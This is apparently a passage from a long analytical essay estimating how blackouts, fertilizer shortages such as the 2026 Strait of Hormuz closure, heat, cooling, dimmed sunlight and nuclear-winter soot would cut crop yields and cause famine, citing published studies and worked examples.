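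They found that a cyberattack on the American grid could severely disrupt the food supply, but that sharing food equally might prevent famine. If an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion damaged the grid and repairs took a year, widespread famine could follow. The length of the blackout seems to matter more than its cause. The Venezuelan test supports the results for short blackouts better than those for long ones, since Venezuela's blackouts lasted days and the rest of the world kept its power.

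Much of this research comes from people connected to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which promotes preparation for such events. The studies share authors and assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams.

Without electricity, cities would run out of water before food. Electric pumps draw water from rivers and wells, push it through filters and keep the pipes under pressure, and other pumps carry sewage away. Backup generators can run the pumps only while they have diesel. Many cities store a day or two of water in towers and reservoirs, and people can survive only about three days without drinking. When the pressure drops, dirty water can seep into the pipes.

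If industry stopped worldwide, most people would not die of thirst, because rivers, rain, hand pumps and shallow wells would still provide water. The greater danger is disease from drinking untreated water. Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) concluded that even without industry, people could meet nearly everyone's non-food needs, including water, sanitation and shelter, in the short and medium term. This is a judgement about what is physically possible, and achieving it would take a great deal of organisation.

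Past blackouts suggest that a worldwide power failure would kill many people, but far fewer than half the population. In 1991, bombing destroyed most of Iraq's generating capacity, and water and sewage treatment broke down. In a survey published in 1992, Ascherio and colleagues estimated about 47,000 excess deaths among young children in the first eight months of 1991, roughly 0.3% of Iraq's population, though the uprisings after the war contributed. Hurricane Maria cut power across Puerto Rico in 2017, in some places for almost a year, and researchers at George Washington University estimated nearly 3,000 excess deaths, about 0.1% of the population. Both places received food, fuel and equipment from outside, but nobody could send such help in a worldwide failure.

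### Three countries that lost their supplies

In the spring of 2021 Sri Lanka's government banned imports of synthetic fertilizer and pesticides, partly to save foreign currency, and told farmers to go organic almost at once. It reversed the policy in November, but by then the main rice season had begun, and the country could barely pay for imports. Rice production the following year was roughly 40% lower than usual. This is somewhat worse than the 32% drop Moersdorf and colleagues predict for rice in the first year of an infrastructure loss, even though Sri Lanka still had electricity and some fuel. The UN estimated in 2022 that 6.3 million people, over a quarter of the population, didn't have reliable access to enough food. But the country imported rice, much of it on Indian credit, and there was no famine.

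Cuba lost more, and for longer. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Cuba's imports of oil, fertilizer and pesticides fell by half or more within a few years. The average diet fell from about 2,900 kilocalories a day in 1988 to about 1,860 in 1993, below the average need of 2,100. Adults lost around 4 or 5 kilograms on average, and more than 50,000 people developed a nerve disease linked to poor nutrition, which damaged many people's sight. Farmers went back to using oxen, and city residents grew vegetables on vacant land. The state kept rationing food, and there was no mass starvation. Deaths from diabetes and heart disease later fell.

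North Korea suffered the same shock, but its farms depended heavily on chemical fertilizer and electric irrigation pumps. By 1993 its imports from Russia had fallen to about a tenth of their late-1980s level. Fertilizer plants and pumps ran short of power, floods in 1995 and 1996 destroyed crops and stored grain, and the harvest fell by roughly half. The public rationing system had begun to fail before the floods, and the government protected the army and the capital. Estimates of the death toll range from about 240,000 to over a million, in a population of about 22 million.

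Cuba and North Korea lost the same supplier at the same time, but they fared differently, largely because of politics and access to food abroad. Even in North Korea, at most about 5% of people died. But all three countries could buy food or receive aid from countries whose farms were working normally. If every country lost its fertilizer at once, Sri Lanka's experience would still be a useful guide to the fall in yields, but not to the risk of famine.

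### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only way out of the Persian Gulf by sea, almost stopped. Traffic picked up during a ceasefire from mid-June to mid-July and then fell again. In late November, 4 to 28 ships a day passed through, depending on who counted them, compared with 85 to 140 before the war, according to The National's *Shipping review shows further pain ahead* (2026).

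The strait matters to farmers because the Gulf uses its cheap gas to make fertilizer for export. Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, put the Gulf's share of world exports at around 45% for urea, 30% for ammonia and 25% for phosphate fertilizer. The International Fertilizer Association reported a lower share for urea, a little over 30%, and about 50% for sulphur. *How Fertilizer Policies Could Exacerbate Hormuz Price Shocks* (Arita, Wang and Glauber, 2026) puts the urea export capacity blocked by the closure at about 21 million tonnes a year. The Gulf exported 994,000 tonnes of fertilizer in September, down from 3.41 million a year earlier (Rahman, 2026, *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies*).

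The disruption stopped factories as well as ships. ABNA's *La crise mondiale des engrais s'aggrave avec les perturbations du trafic*, an Iranian news agency's summary of reports from Reuters and others, reports that Qatar halted its production of liquefied natural gas in March and then its urea and ammonia plants. In November Egyptian fertilizer producers learned that their gas supply would fall by another 33%, after an earlier cut of 20%. *The Iran war's impacts on global fertilizer markets and food production* (Hebebrand, Glauber and colleagues, 2026) points out that South Asia was vulnerable because it buys both fertilizer from the Gulf and gas to make its own. India avoided a shortage by importing enough gas to keep its plants running and buying urea abroad.

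Prices rose quickly, but nitrogen soon became cheaper again. Indian buyers were paying nearly $950 a tonne for urea in May, but the price later fell to about $400, according to Minval Politika, an Azerbaijani news site that summarised a *Financial Times* report. The same report includes trade data from the International Trade Centre, a joint agency of the UN and the World Trade Organization. Urea imports from suppliers that ship through the strait fell by 85%, but total imports fell by only 6% because other producers increased their shipments by more than a quarter. Egypt nearly doubled its exports, and Nigeria's rose by 81%.

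*How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (International Food Policy Research Institute, September 2026) found that nitrogen markets were returning to pre-war levels. Those levels were already high, since fertilizer prices had risen by 18% in 2025, according to *Chokepoint*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Phosphate did not recover in the same way. Berliner Zeitung's *Engpass bei Schwefel treibt Preise für Phosphatdünger nach oben* reported IFPRI's finding that phosphate fertilizer still cost 25 to 30% more than before the war, and that the price of sulphur had more than doubled since January. An August bulletin from the International Fertilizer Development Center (IFDC, 2026) said that a shortage of sulphur led some phosphate producers to cut output and others to shut down.

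FAO's *Protracted Strait of Hormuz crisis could turn into global agrifood catastrophe* (2026) warned in April that farmers who used fewer inputs would get lower yields later in the year and in 2027. In October Alvaro Lario, president of the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), said the effects were becoming visible in harvests. Stocks of fertilizer and fuel had cushioned the shock at first, but farmers were now planting more cautiously and using less fertilizer. According to Arab News, he also said farm commodity prices had risen 13% in the third quarter, though El Niño and trouble with Black Sea wheat contributed.

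In November, Jorge Moreira da Silva, who coordinates the UN's effort to get fertilizer through the strait, warned that up to 45 million people could face severe food insecurity if farmers missed their planting seasons. UA.News' *UN official urges Iran and US to allow fertilizer shipments* reported that the countries he named as in trouble included Sudan, where food prices had doubled in six months, and Nepal, where farmers could no longer afford fertilizer.

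Yet the world had a near-record cereal harvest in 2026, probably because it lost very little of its fertilizer. Countries export less than a third of the nearly 200 million tonnes of urea they make each year, so a 6% fall in imports is a loss of about 2% of production. Farmers had also bought or spread much of the fertilizer for the northern harvest before the shortage reached them. The 2027 harvest will be a better test of the shortage's effect, since FAO expected part of the damage to appear then.

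### From a small cut to a total one

A small loss of fertilizer costs proportionately much less than a large one, because each extra kilogram of nitrogen adds less grain than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that a field yields

Y = 4 + 0.04N − 0.0001N²

tonnes per hectare, where N is the nitrogen applied in kilograms per hectare. The field yields most at 200 kilograms, when the harvest is 8 tonnes. Cutting the fertilizer by 10% reduces the harvest by only 0.5%, and cutting it by half reduces the harvest by 12.5%. Cutting it completely reduces the harvest by 50%. Anyone who drew a straight line from the mild result of a 10% cut would predict a loss of 5% from a total cut, ten times too small.

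A shortage that works through prices can do more harm than the world total suggests, because high prices tend to take fertilizer from poorer farmers, who use less and lose more grain for each kilogram they give up. On the curve, giving up 20 kilograms reduces the harvest by 0.04 tonnes for a farmer who uses 200 kilograms and by 0.68 tonnes, 17 times as much, for one who uses 40. South Africa, Kenya and Mozambique had bought over 70% of their imported urea from suppliers that use the strait, and the head of the International Trade Centre said that many developing countries could now find new suppliers but struggled to pay them.

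The closure is therefore good evidence about adaptation to a partial shortage. Within months, other producers replaced most of the missing urea, and farmers cut back on phosphate and potash to protect their nitrogen use. These responses depended on idle capacity elsewhere, stocks, and the expectation that the strait would reopen. A total and lasting loss would remove all three, and probably diesel, pesticides and irrigation as well. The infrastructure-loss models and Sri Lanka's harvest are better evidence for that case, and both suggest losses of around 35 to 60%.

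While phosphate producers were short of sulphur, IFDC noted, demand continued from the "deeper-pocketed metals sector". The infrastructure-loss studies leave out this kind of competition. Much of the metals sector's demand comes from nickel for electric-car batteries. Nickel processors used 3.5 million tonnes of sulphuric acid in 2021 and 16 million in 2025, according to The Indian Express.

An industry that grew much faster could take gas, sulphur and electricity away from farmers in the same way, by paying more for them, or by seizing them if nobody could stop it. Harvests would then fall even if power stations and factories kept running and the temperature, sunlight and air hardly changed. But making ammonia takes only about 1% of the world's primary energy. An industry that left people even a small share of its output could spare that much, so it could cause mass famine this way only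 if it took nearly everything or its operators didn't care whether farms were supplied.

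## What crops need: temperature, light and water

Even with plenty of fertilizer and diesel, a farmer can't harvest much if the season is too cold, dark or dry. Nearly all grain grows outdoors, on more than 700 million hectares, which is too much land to cover with greenhouses. A modest disruption is therefore most likely to be deadly if it changes temperature, sunlight or rain.

### How a plant makes grain

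Leaves use sunlight to combine carbon dioxide from the air with water and make sugar. The plant burns some of the sugar to stay alive and builds the rest into leaves, stems, roots and finally grain. Much of the nitrogen it takes from the soil goes into the proteins that carry out photosynthesis, so a crop short of nitrogen has thin, pale foliage and captures less light. The pores that let carbon dioxide into the leaves also let water escape. When the roots can't replace this water, the pores close and growth slows or stops. Temperature controls how fast the plant grows and how many days it takes to ripen.

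Agronomists often write the result as a product:

Y = Q × f × e × h

Here Q is the usable sunlight that falls on the field during the season, f is the fraction the leaves absorb, e is the plant matter made per unit of absorbed light, and h is the share of that matter that ends up in the grain. For a good maize field, Q is roughly 1,200 megajoules per square metre, f is 60%, e is 3.3 grams per megajoule and h is one half. These values give a yield of about 1,190 grams per square metre, or 12 tonnes per hectare, close to what good farms in the American Midwest harvest.

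The formula helps to separate gradual losses from sudden ones. Dimmer skies reduce Q, and the harvest falls roughly in proportion. Shortages of nitrogen or water reduce f and e, usually gradually. But a frost or heatwave during flowering can reduce h almost to zero, leaving leafy plants with little grain. According to *Implications of climate change for agricultural productivity in the early twenty-first century*, a few days above 32 °C at flowering can drastically reduce the yield of many crops.

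### Heat

Most early studies related yields to the average temperature of a month or season. An average doesn't show how hot the afternoons were, since a day that ranges from 15 to 35 °C has the same mean as a steady day at 25 °C. In *Nonlinear temperature effects indicate severe damages to U.S. crop yields*, Schlenker and Roberts (2009) instead estimated how long crops in most American counties spent at each degree of temperature in every growing season from 1950 to 2005. They related these hours to the counties' yields, with over 100,000 observations for maize alone.

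In American fields, yields rose slowly with temperature up to 29 °C for maize, 30 °C for soybeans and 32 °C for cotton, and fell steeply above that. Replacing one full day at 29 °C with a full day at 40 °C cut the year's maize yield by about 7%. The method adds up hours, so three afternoons with eight hours each at 40 °C would count as one full day.

Schlenker and Roberts also tested whether farmers adapt to heat. They measured its effect in two ways, by comparing different years in the same county and by comparing counties with different climates. Farmers in hot counties have had generations to find suitable varieties and methods. If those efforts had worked, heat should have appeared less harmful in the comparison between counties. The two results were nearly the same. The temperature at which harm begins also did not change between 1950–77 and 1978–2005, although average yields roughly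 doubled.

Using one climate model, they predicted that average yields of the three crops would fall by 30–46% before the end of the century in the slowest warming scenario and by 63–82% in the fastest. These figures assume that farmers keep growing the crops where they do now, and they leave out the boost that extra carbon dioxide gives to photosynthesis. High prices would also encourage plant breeders to work on heat tolerance. The curve is better supported than the forecast. *Consistent negative response of US crops to high temperatures* (Schauberger, 2017) found the same kind of damage in observed yields and in crop models, which simulate a plant's growth day by day.

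Heat harms crops partly by drying them out, because hot air draws more water from leaves and soil. In Schlenker and Roberts's data, extreme heat reduced maize yields less where June and July were wet. *Interactions between temperature and drought in global and regional crop yield variability* (Matiu, Ankerst and Menzel, 2017) found that heat and dryness significantly reduced maize, soybean and wheat yields between 1961 and 2014.

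*Temperature increase reduces global yields of major crops* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2017) combined four kinds of evidence: crop models run on a global grid, crop models run for particular sites, statistical studies of past yields, and 54 experiments that warmed plants in the field. The table gives the average global yield loss for each degree of global warming, without adaptation, better varieties or the effect of carbon dioxide.

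| Crop | Loss of global yield per °C | Examples of national losses per °C |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 7.4% | United States 10.3%, India 5.2% |
| Wheat | 6.0% | India 9.1%, China 2.6% |
| Rice | 3.2% | India 6.6% |
| Soybeans | 3.1% | United States 6.8% |

The margins of error are wide enough that the ranges for rice and soybeans include zero, and the loss for maize could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. Most of the evidence comes from about 2 °C of warming, so Zhao and colleagues warn that losses per degree would probably be larger at around 4 °C.

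Farmers do adapt to heat, but this offsets only part of the damage. *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (Hultgren, Carleton and colleagues, 2025, a summary from the Climate Impact Lab research consortium) uses yields of six staple crops from more than 12,600 regions, which together produce two-thirds of the world's crop calories. It assumes that farmers with similar climates, incomes and irrigation make similar choices, and uses this to estimate how farmers would behave if their region became hotter or richer. It estimates that each degree of warming reduces world food production by about 120 kilocalories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption. Adaptation and rising incomes offset 23% of the losses in 2050 and 34% at the end of the century.

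Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Climate change cuts global crop yields, even when farmers adapt* contrasts the result from Hultgren and colleagues with earlier studies that expected warming to increase world food production, and adds that earlier researchers had assumed either perfect adaptation or none. *New science of climate change impacts on agriculture implies higher social cost*, which pools 1,010 published estimates for the four main crops, also found that higher temperatures reduce yields almost everywhere, before accounting for carbon dioxide or adaptation.

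Even by the more pessimistic estimate, 4 °C of warming would cut the food supply by about 480 kilocalories per person per day, from about 3,000 to roughly 2,500, which is still above the average need of 2,100. At that rate of 120 kilocalories per degree, it would take about 16 °C of warming to bring the supply down to 1,050, the level below which most people would die even with ideal sharing. A linear extrapolation that far is unreliable, because losses grow faster as temperatures rise, and outdoor work would become deadly in many places first. Still, starving most of humanity would take far more warming than the 2 to 4 °C that most crop studies consider.

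### Cold

Cooling is more dangerous to the northern grain belts, because a crop that doesn't ripen before the autumn frost may yield almost nothing. The risk depends on the length of the frost-free season, which is the number of days between the last spring frost and the first autumn frost, and on accumulated warmth, which is measured in growing-degree days.

Each variety of maize needs a roughly fixed amount of warmth between sprouting and maturity. American farmers calculate it in degrees Fahrenheit, using a formula given in NDSU Extension's *Basics of Corn Production in North Dakota*, a guide from the state university's farm advisory service:

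growing-degree days = (day's maximum + day's minimum) / 2 − 50

Temperatures above 86 °F (30 °C) count as 86 and temperatures below 50 °F (10 °C) count as 50, because maize gains little from heat above that range and hardly grows below it. A day with a high of 80 °F and a low of 56 °F adds 18 units. If the same day were 3 °C (5.4 °F) cooler, it would add only 12.6 units, a 30% loss of useful warmth.

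North Dakota lies near the cold edge of the American maize belt. In its southeast, the warmest part, fields normally receive a little over 2,400 growing degree days between 1 May and 1 October. According to NDSU Extension, maize that ripens in 85 days needs 2,050 to 2,150. Even an 80-day variety needs about 1,950, according to SDSU Extension in neighbouring South Dakota (*2019 corn growing degree day update*, 2019).

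Now suppose that every one of those 153 days is 3 °C cooler:

153 × 5.4 ≈ 826 units lost

2,400 − 826 ≈ 1,570 units left

None of these varieties would ripen. The margin over the 80-day variety is only 450 units, so a cooling of about 1.6 °C would use it up.

The calculation is crude. The loss is less than 5.4 units a day when cold nights or very hot afternoons reach the formula's limits, but even if this reduced the 826-unit loss by a quarter, the total would be only about 1,780. Michigan State University Extension's *Using growing degree days in making corn hybrid maturity selections* shows that maize planted late needs somewhat fewer units, which would help a little. Other corrections would lower the total. Maize accumulates no units until it sprouts, usually well after 1 May, and a colder climate would probably bring the autumn frost forward. Waiting for more warmth in October wouldn't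 help much, since NDSU Extension reports that Fargo, in the same part of the state, has historically gained no units after 25 October.

The far north of North Dakota normally gets fewer than 1,700 units, about what the southeast would have left after a cooling of 2.5 °C. Farmers there rely more on crops such as wheat and canola, which grow at lower temperatures. Southeastern farmers could do the same if they knew about the cooling before they bought seed. Farther north, in Saskatchewan, the main likely limits on late-sown wheat are the short growing season and dryness near maturity, according to *How Early Can the Seeding Dates of Spring Wheat Be* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2012).

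If nights are too cool while rice pollen is forming, many grains stay empty, however well the plant grows before and after. Japan had an unusually cold summer in 1993, and its rice harvest was about a quarter below normal. The country had to import over two million tonnes.

Much of the world's traded wheat and maize grows near such limits, in Canada, the northern United States, Ukraine and Russia. The interiors of northern continents also cool more than the planet as a whole, so a global fall of about 2 °C could mean a fall of 3 °C in North Dakota. Cooling would do less harm in hot countries and might raise some yields there, at least until nights became cold enough to damage rice.

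### Light

All else equal, a crop that absorbs 10% less light makes roughly 10% less grain. The loss is sometimes smaller because a single leaf can receive more light than it can use. The top leaves of wheat, rice and soybeans, which are C3 plants, reach their maximum rate of photosynthesis well below full sunlight, while the leaves beneath them are in shade. Maize uses a different chemical pathway, called C4, and its leaves continue to photosynthesize faster as light gets stronger.

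Haze scatters sunlight, so the light reaches the field from the whole sky instead of one direction. The top leaves lose some light they couldn't have used, and shaded leaves get more. Plants can therefore grow as well or better under a thin haze, even though less light arrives in total.

When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991, it put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the atmosphere. The gas formed sulphate droplets that spread around the world and stayed in the upper atmosphere for a couple of years. Proctor, Hsiang and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating global agricultural effects of geoengineering using volcanic eruptions*, used records from 859 ground stations to measure the change in light. Direct sunlight fell by 21%, scattered light rose by 20%, and total sunlight fell by only 2.5%.

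They then compared each country's yields in hazy and clear years, allowing for temperature, rainfall, cloud and El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that disturbs weather worldwide. They inferred that the change in light alone had cut maize yields by 9.3% and yields of the C3 crops by 4.8%. The smaller loss for C3 crops is consistent with theory, since they gain more from scattered light. But both losses are surprisingly large. If yields had fallen in proportion to total light, they would have dropped by about 2.5%, and scattering should have made the loss smaller still.

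Clark, Kravitz and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Natural analogs for geoengineering suggest modest radiative plant gains*, a preprint from November. Proctor and colleagues gave every country the same weight, however little maize it grew. Their sample also included southern Africa, where a severe drought in 1992 left maize yields about 40% below what the controls predicted. El Niño caused the drought, but it struck the year after the eruption. Clark and colleagues applied the same statistical model to a scenario in which governments spray sulphate into the upper atmosphere to offset warming. Weighting countries by their maize area shrank the estimated harm from dimmer light from 5.4% to 3%, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. When they also left out nine southern African countries, the estimated harm disappeared.

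They also measured photosynthesis under wildfire smoke at four maize fields and four forests in the United States, and found that it rose by an average of 7.9% at the maize sites. This is weaker evidence about harvests than the reanalysis of the yields, because a plant can photosynthesise more without making more grain, and smoke lasts for days rather than a whole growing season. On present evidence, the change in light from a haze like Pinatubo's probably raises or lowers harvests by a few per cent at most.

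A lasting haze would matter much more because of the cold it would cause. Pinatubo cooled the planet by only about 0.5 °C, largely because the sulphate fell out before the oceans had time to cool. *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009) estimates that the same haze would have caused about six times as much cooling if it had stayed up indefinitely. A 2.5% loss of total sunlight would then have cooled the planet by around 3 °C, enough to stop maize from ripening in North Dakota.

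Scattering can't make up for a large loss of light. If sunlight fell by half, shaded leaves would gain little, and yields would fall by something like half. Soot also absorbs light instead of mostly scattering it, so crops would gain little from scattering in the scenarios that nuclear winter studies describe. But darkness alone would destroy two-thirds of the world's harvest only if roughly two-thirds of the sunlight were blocked, and cold would end farming across the northern grain belts long before that point.

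### Water

In the eastern United States, Schlenker and Roberts found that maize yields are highest with about 635 millimetres of rain between March and August, and soybean yields with about 690. On one hectare, 635 millimetres of rain is 6,350 tonnes of water. For a harvest of 10 tonnes of maize, that is about 635 litres of rain per kilogram, though some of the rain runs off or evaporates from the soil.

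Rain-fed crops depend on the rain that falls during the season and the water stored in the soil. Irrigated crops also get water from rivers, reservoirs or wells. About four-fifths of the world's cropland is rain-fed, but the irrigated fifth produces around two-fifths of the food. In the United States, farmers irrigate only 18% of the maize area and 9% of the soybean area. Irrigation protects crops from a dry month and reduces heat damage. *Evidence of sweet corn yield losses from rising temperatures* reports that a warmer growing season hurt rain-fed sweet corn more than irrigated sweet corn.

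A cooler world is generally a drier one. Sunlight evaporates most of the water that falls as rain, so when less sunlight reaches the surface, less rain falls. Each degree of cooling reduces the water vapour that air can hold by about 7%, though total rainfall changes by less, perhaps 2 or 3% per degree. Monsoon rain can decline more. Monsoon winds blow from the sea because the land is hotter in summer, and they weaken when the sky dims because land cools faster than the ocean. India, Southeast Asia and West Africa depend on these rains to grow much of their food.

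The Pinatubo eruption also gives some evidence for this. Proctor and colleagues and *Conditional pathways-based climate attribution* (2024) both cite earlier work showing that global precipitation fell afterwards. An El Niño happened at the same time, so the size of the volcano's contribution is uncertain.

Plants lose less water in cold air, so a cooler crop needs somewhat less rain. If the cooling were modest, most of the harm in the north would probably come from grain failing to ripen, and in the monsoon regions from lack of rain. Reservoirs and wells could supply irrigated farms through a dry year or two, as long as their pumps had power.

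### The same change in decades or in one year

If the world warmed by 4 °C over 75 years, food consumption per person would be about 17% lower than it would otherwise have been, on the estimate by Hultgren and colleagues. That is a loss of less than a quarter of a per cent a year. World cereal yields have been growing by more than 1% a year, so harvests could keep rising through most of the warming, though growth might slow or stop for some crops. *Responses of crop yield growth to global temperature and socioeconomic changes* (Iizumi, Furuya and colleagues, 2017) used a global crop model and found that average maize and soybean yields would stagnate with warming even if farmers adjusted their methods. Stagnant yields would be a serious problem for a growing population, but they would not cause a famine that killed billions.

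A 17% fall in harvests within one year would be more than three times the worst annual fall in cereal production since 1961. Grain stocks could cover the shortfall for a little under two years if grain could go wherever people needed it. The adaptation that Hultgren and colleagues measure would hardly help, because breeders need about ten years to produce a new variety, and farmers need years to build irrigation or move a crop to a cooler region. Estimates of losses without adaptation, like those of Zhao and colleagues, would so be the better guide.

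SCOPE's *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume II*, a 1980s assessment by an international committee of scientists, warned against relying too heavily on studies of gradual climate change. People have time to compensate at least partly for slow changes, which also don't arrive together with a breakdown of society. Similarly, *Using insurance data to quantify the multidimensional impacts of warming temperatures* observes that buyers and suppliers in ordinary markets can adjust to a lower expected yield, while unexpected shortfalls often bring price spikes and unrest.

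The best-known example of a sudden change in climate followed the eruption of Tambora in Indonesia in April 1815. Global temperature fell by well under 1 °C, but parts of western Europe and New England were several degrees colder than usual in the summer of 1816. New England had frosts in June, July and August. Harvests failed, and grain prices more than doubled in parts of Europe. Farmers could not have known in advance to plant hardier crops. The weather recovered within a few years. If an industrial expansion doubled every year, each season could be further from normal than the last, and farmers could no longer rely on past seasons to choose their seed.

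### Several regions at once

A simple example shows why importers lost more in Jehn and colleagues' trade model when the damage fell mainly on the big exporters. In a world that harvests 100 units of grain, exporting countries grow 34, eat 17 and sell 17 to the other countries, which grow 66 themselves. The 17 units traded are close to the real share of cereals that crosses borders.

If every field loses 10% of its harvest, the exporters grow 30.6 units. After feeding their own people as before, they have 13.6 left to sell, so trade falls by 20%. If only the exporters lose crops, and they lose 30%, the world harvest still falls by about 10%. But the exporters then grow only 23.8 units and have 6.8 left to sell, so trade falls by 60%.

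The effects of heat would probably be closer to the second pattern. Hultgren and colleagues project some of the worst losses in the rich breadbaskets, with yields up to 41% lower under very high emissions, because summers there are mild now and farmers have little experience with heat. Cooling would also hit many of the main exporters, for the same reasons as in North Dakota.

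## Sudden loss of sunlight: what nuclear winter studies found

A sunlight reduction is a sudden fall in the light reaching the ground, caused by soot, ash or sulphate in the upper atmosphere. It would bring cold weather, dim light and weak monsoons within a year. Researchers have mostly studied it as a consequence of nuclear war. Their work bears on the argument about industry because they estimate how many people would have nothing to eat after a physical disruption of a stated size, which very little other research does.

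### From soot to hunger

In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that fires after a nuclear war would make enough smoke to change the weather. A year later Richard Turco, Owen Toon and colleagues calculated that the smoke could drastically cool the continents, and called the result nuclear winter. In *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (2008), Toon, Turco and Alan Robock of Rutgers University warned that a war with a hundred Hiroshima-sized weapons would threaten the whole world, and that one with a few thousand would be catastrophic.

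How dangerous smoke is depends on how high it rises, because rain washes it out of the lower atmosphere in about a week but not out of the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather. Black soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which then rises and carries the soot higher. Satellites recorded this after the Australian wildfires of 2019–20, when smoke climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered.

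Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) followed the consequences from the stratosphere to the food supply of each country. Their calculation has six links:

1. (Soot) They did not simulate any fires. They took six loads of soot, from 5 to 150 Tg, out of earlier studies of possible wars, and put each load into a model atmosphere during one week in May. The loads from 5 to 47 Tg represent wars between India and Pakistan. The 150 Tg load represents a war between the United States, its allies and Russia.
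2. (Climate) The Community Earth System Model, which simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and sea ice together, gave the sunlight, temperature and rainfall of the following 15 years.
3. (Crops) A crop model called CLM5crop turned this weather into harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat on today's cropland. Xia and colleagues assumed that every other crop would lose the same share.
4. (Fish) A fisheries model called BOATS gave the change in the ocean catch.
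5. (Food) They combined these results with FAO data for 2010 on what each country grew, ate, wasted and fed to animals. They assumed that international food trade would stop and that people would eat all stored food in the first year.
6. (People) They counted how many people each country's food could support in the second year at an average of 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough for an underweight population to keep working. Everybody else in the calculation gets nothing.

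The last step is grim, but it gives the smallest number of deaths that a country could achieve with the food it had.

With 5 Tg of soot, calories from the four crops fall by an average of 7% over the first five years, more than any annual fall in cereal production since 1961. Crop calories fall by up to 50% with 47 Tg and by about 90% in the third and fourth years with 150 Tg. Fish stocks decline less, because the ocean cools slowly, but wild-caught sea fish supply only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

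The table gives the results for the second year, assuming people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. The shares are of the 6.7 billion people who lived in 2010 in the countries the study covers.

| Soot (Tg) | Change in the world's food calories | People without food | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +14% | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | −6% | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | −17% | 1.4 billion | 21% |
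| 37 | −28% | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | −37% | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | −77% | 5.3 billion | 80% |

In the 5 Tg case, the calories available to people rise because they gain more from eating animal feed than they lose from smaller harvests. Yet 255 million people still don't get enough food, mainly because importing countries can't buy grain. Even with normal harvests and today's diets, ending trade would leave about 5% of people without enough food.

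### Where the line for "most humans" falls

Half of the study's population is 3.35 billion people, so without trade, the amount of soot needed to kill most humans is between 47 and 150 Tg. The study has no scenario between those two amounts.

The share of people without food rises by about 0.64 percentage points per teragram between 37 and 47 Tg, and by an average of 0.41 points per teragram between 47 and 150 Tg. Starting from 37.5% at 47 Tg, it would reach 50% at about 67 Tg at the faster rate and at about 78 Tg at the slower one. By this rough interpolation, the share probably reaches 50% near 70 Tg.

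According to Xia and colleagues' figures, 5 Tg of soot would reduce average sunlight over cropland by about 10 watts per square metre (6%), and 150 Tg would reduce it by 130 watts (about 74%). The air over cropland would cool by up to 1.5 °C with 5 Tg and 14.8 °C with 150 Tg. The cold would be deepest within a year or two and last for more than ten years.

The loss of light doesn't grow in proportion to the soot. For loads up to about 5 Tg, the National Academies found that models agree on a loss of about 2.7 watts per square metre for each teragram, averaged over the globe. At that rate 150 Tg would remove 405 watts, more than twice as much as reaches the ground. Soot can't block light that other soot has already absorbed, so a better approximation is

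share of sunlight remaining = e^(−kM)

where M is the soot in teragrams and k measures how strongly each teragram dims the sky. The 150 Tg result gives k = 0.009. Toon, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), whose climate simulations Xia's team used for the wars between India and Pakistan, found that 36 Tg would cut sunlight at the surface by about 35%, which gives k = 0.012. With M = 70, the loss is 47% on the lower value and 57% on the higher.

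The National Academies expect temperature to respond roughly in proportion to the change in light. If a 74% loss cools cropland by 14.8 °C, a 50% loss would cool it by about 10 °C. On this model, most humans would die if farmland lost about half its sunlight and cooled by about 10 °C for at least two years, and countries stopped trading food. The 10 °C figure is rough, and another climate model could easily shift it by several degrees.

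Cooling of less than 2 °C would stop maize from ripening in North Dakota, but the threshold for killing most humans is as high as 10 °C because billions of people live in warm countries. Most of humanity dies only when farming fails in the tropics and subtropics as well as in the north. With 47 Tg of soot, food calories fall by 82% in China, 89% in Russia and 79% in the United States, but by only 18% in India and 16% in Pakistan. With 150 Tg, they fall by 65% in India and 84% in Pakistan.

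The table also helps estimate how much food the world would have to lose before most people died under imperfect sharing, which the famine record left open. At the larger loads, the share of people without food is nearly the same as the share of calories lost. Losing about half the world's food would therefore kill most people if each country fed its own people efficiently but sent nothing abroad. With ideal worldwide sharing, the figure was about 65%.

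### The same sky with better sharing

Xia and colleagues calculated how far the remaining food would go if the whole world shared it equally. If people changed nothing else, everyone could carry on normal activity with 5 Tg of soot. They could manage with 16 Tg if households wasted 10% of their food instead of 20%, and everyone could get enough to survive with 27 Tg if nobody wasted any. In the most optimistic case, where people also eat all the crops that now go to livestock, there would be enough food for everyone even with 47 Tg.

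The same 47 Tg of soot therefore kills 2.5 billion people or none, depending on what governments and households do. For a disruption of this size, trade and food sharing matter more than a few extra teragrams.

With 150 Tg of soot, the world would have 71% fewer calories than people ate in 2010, even if they ate half of the livestock feed and wasted nothing. That is about 665 kilocalories per person per day, enough to support only about a third of humanity at 1,911 each. Eating the rest of the feed would probably add a few per cent more. So even with ideal sharing, most people would die unless they found food that didn't depend on ordinary farming. The amount of soot needed to kill most people under ideal sharing is probably somewhere above 100 Tg.

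### Which way the estimates lean

Several assumptions make the death toll too high. The study assumes that food trade stops completely, which is extreme but not absurd after a nuclear war. It assumes that farmers keep planting the same crops in the same places, so Canadians don't switch to hardier grains and nobody clears new land in the tropics. It also leaves out the resilient foods that industry might be able to produce.

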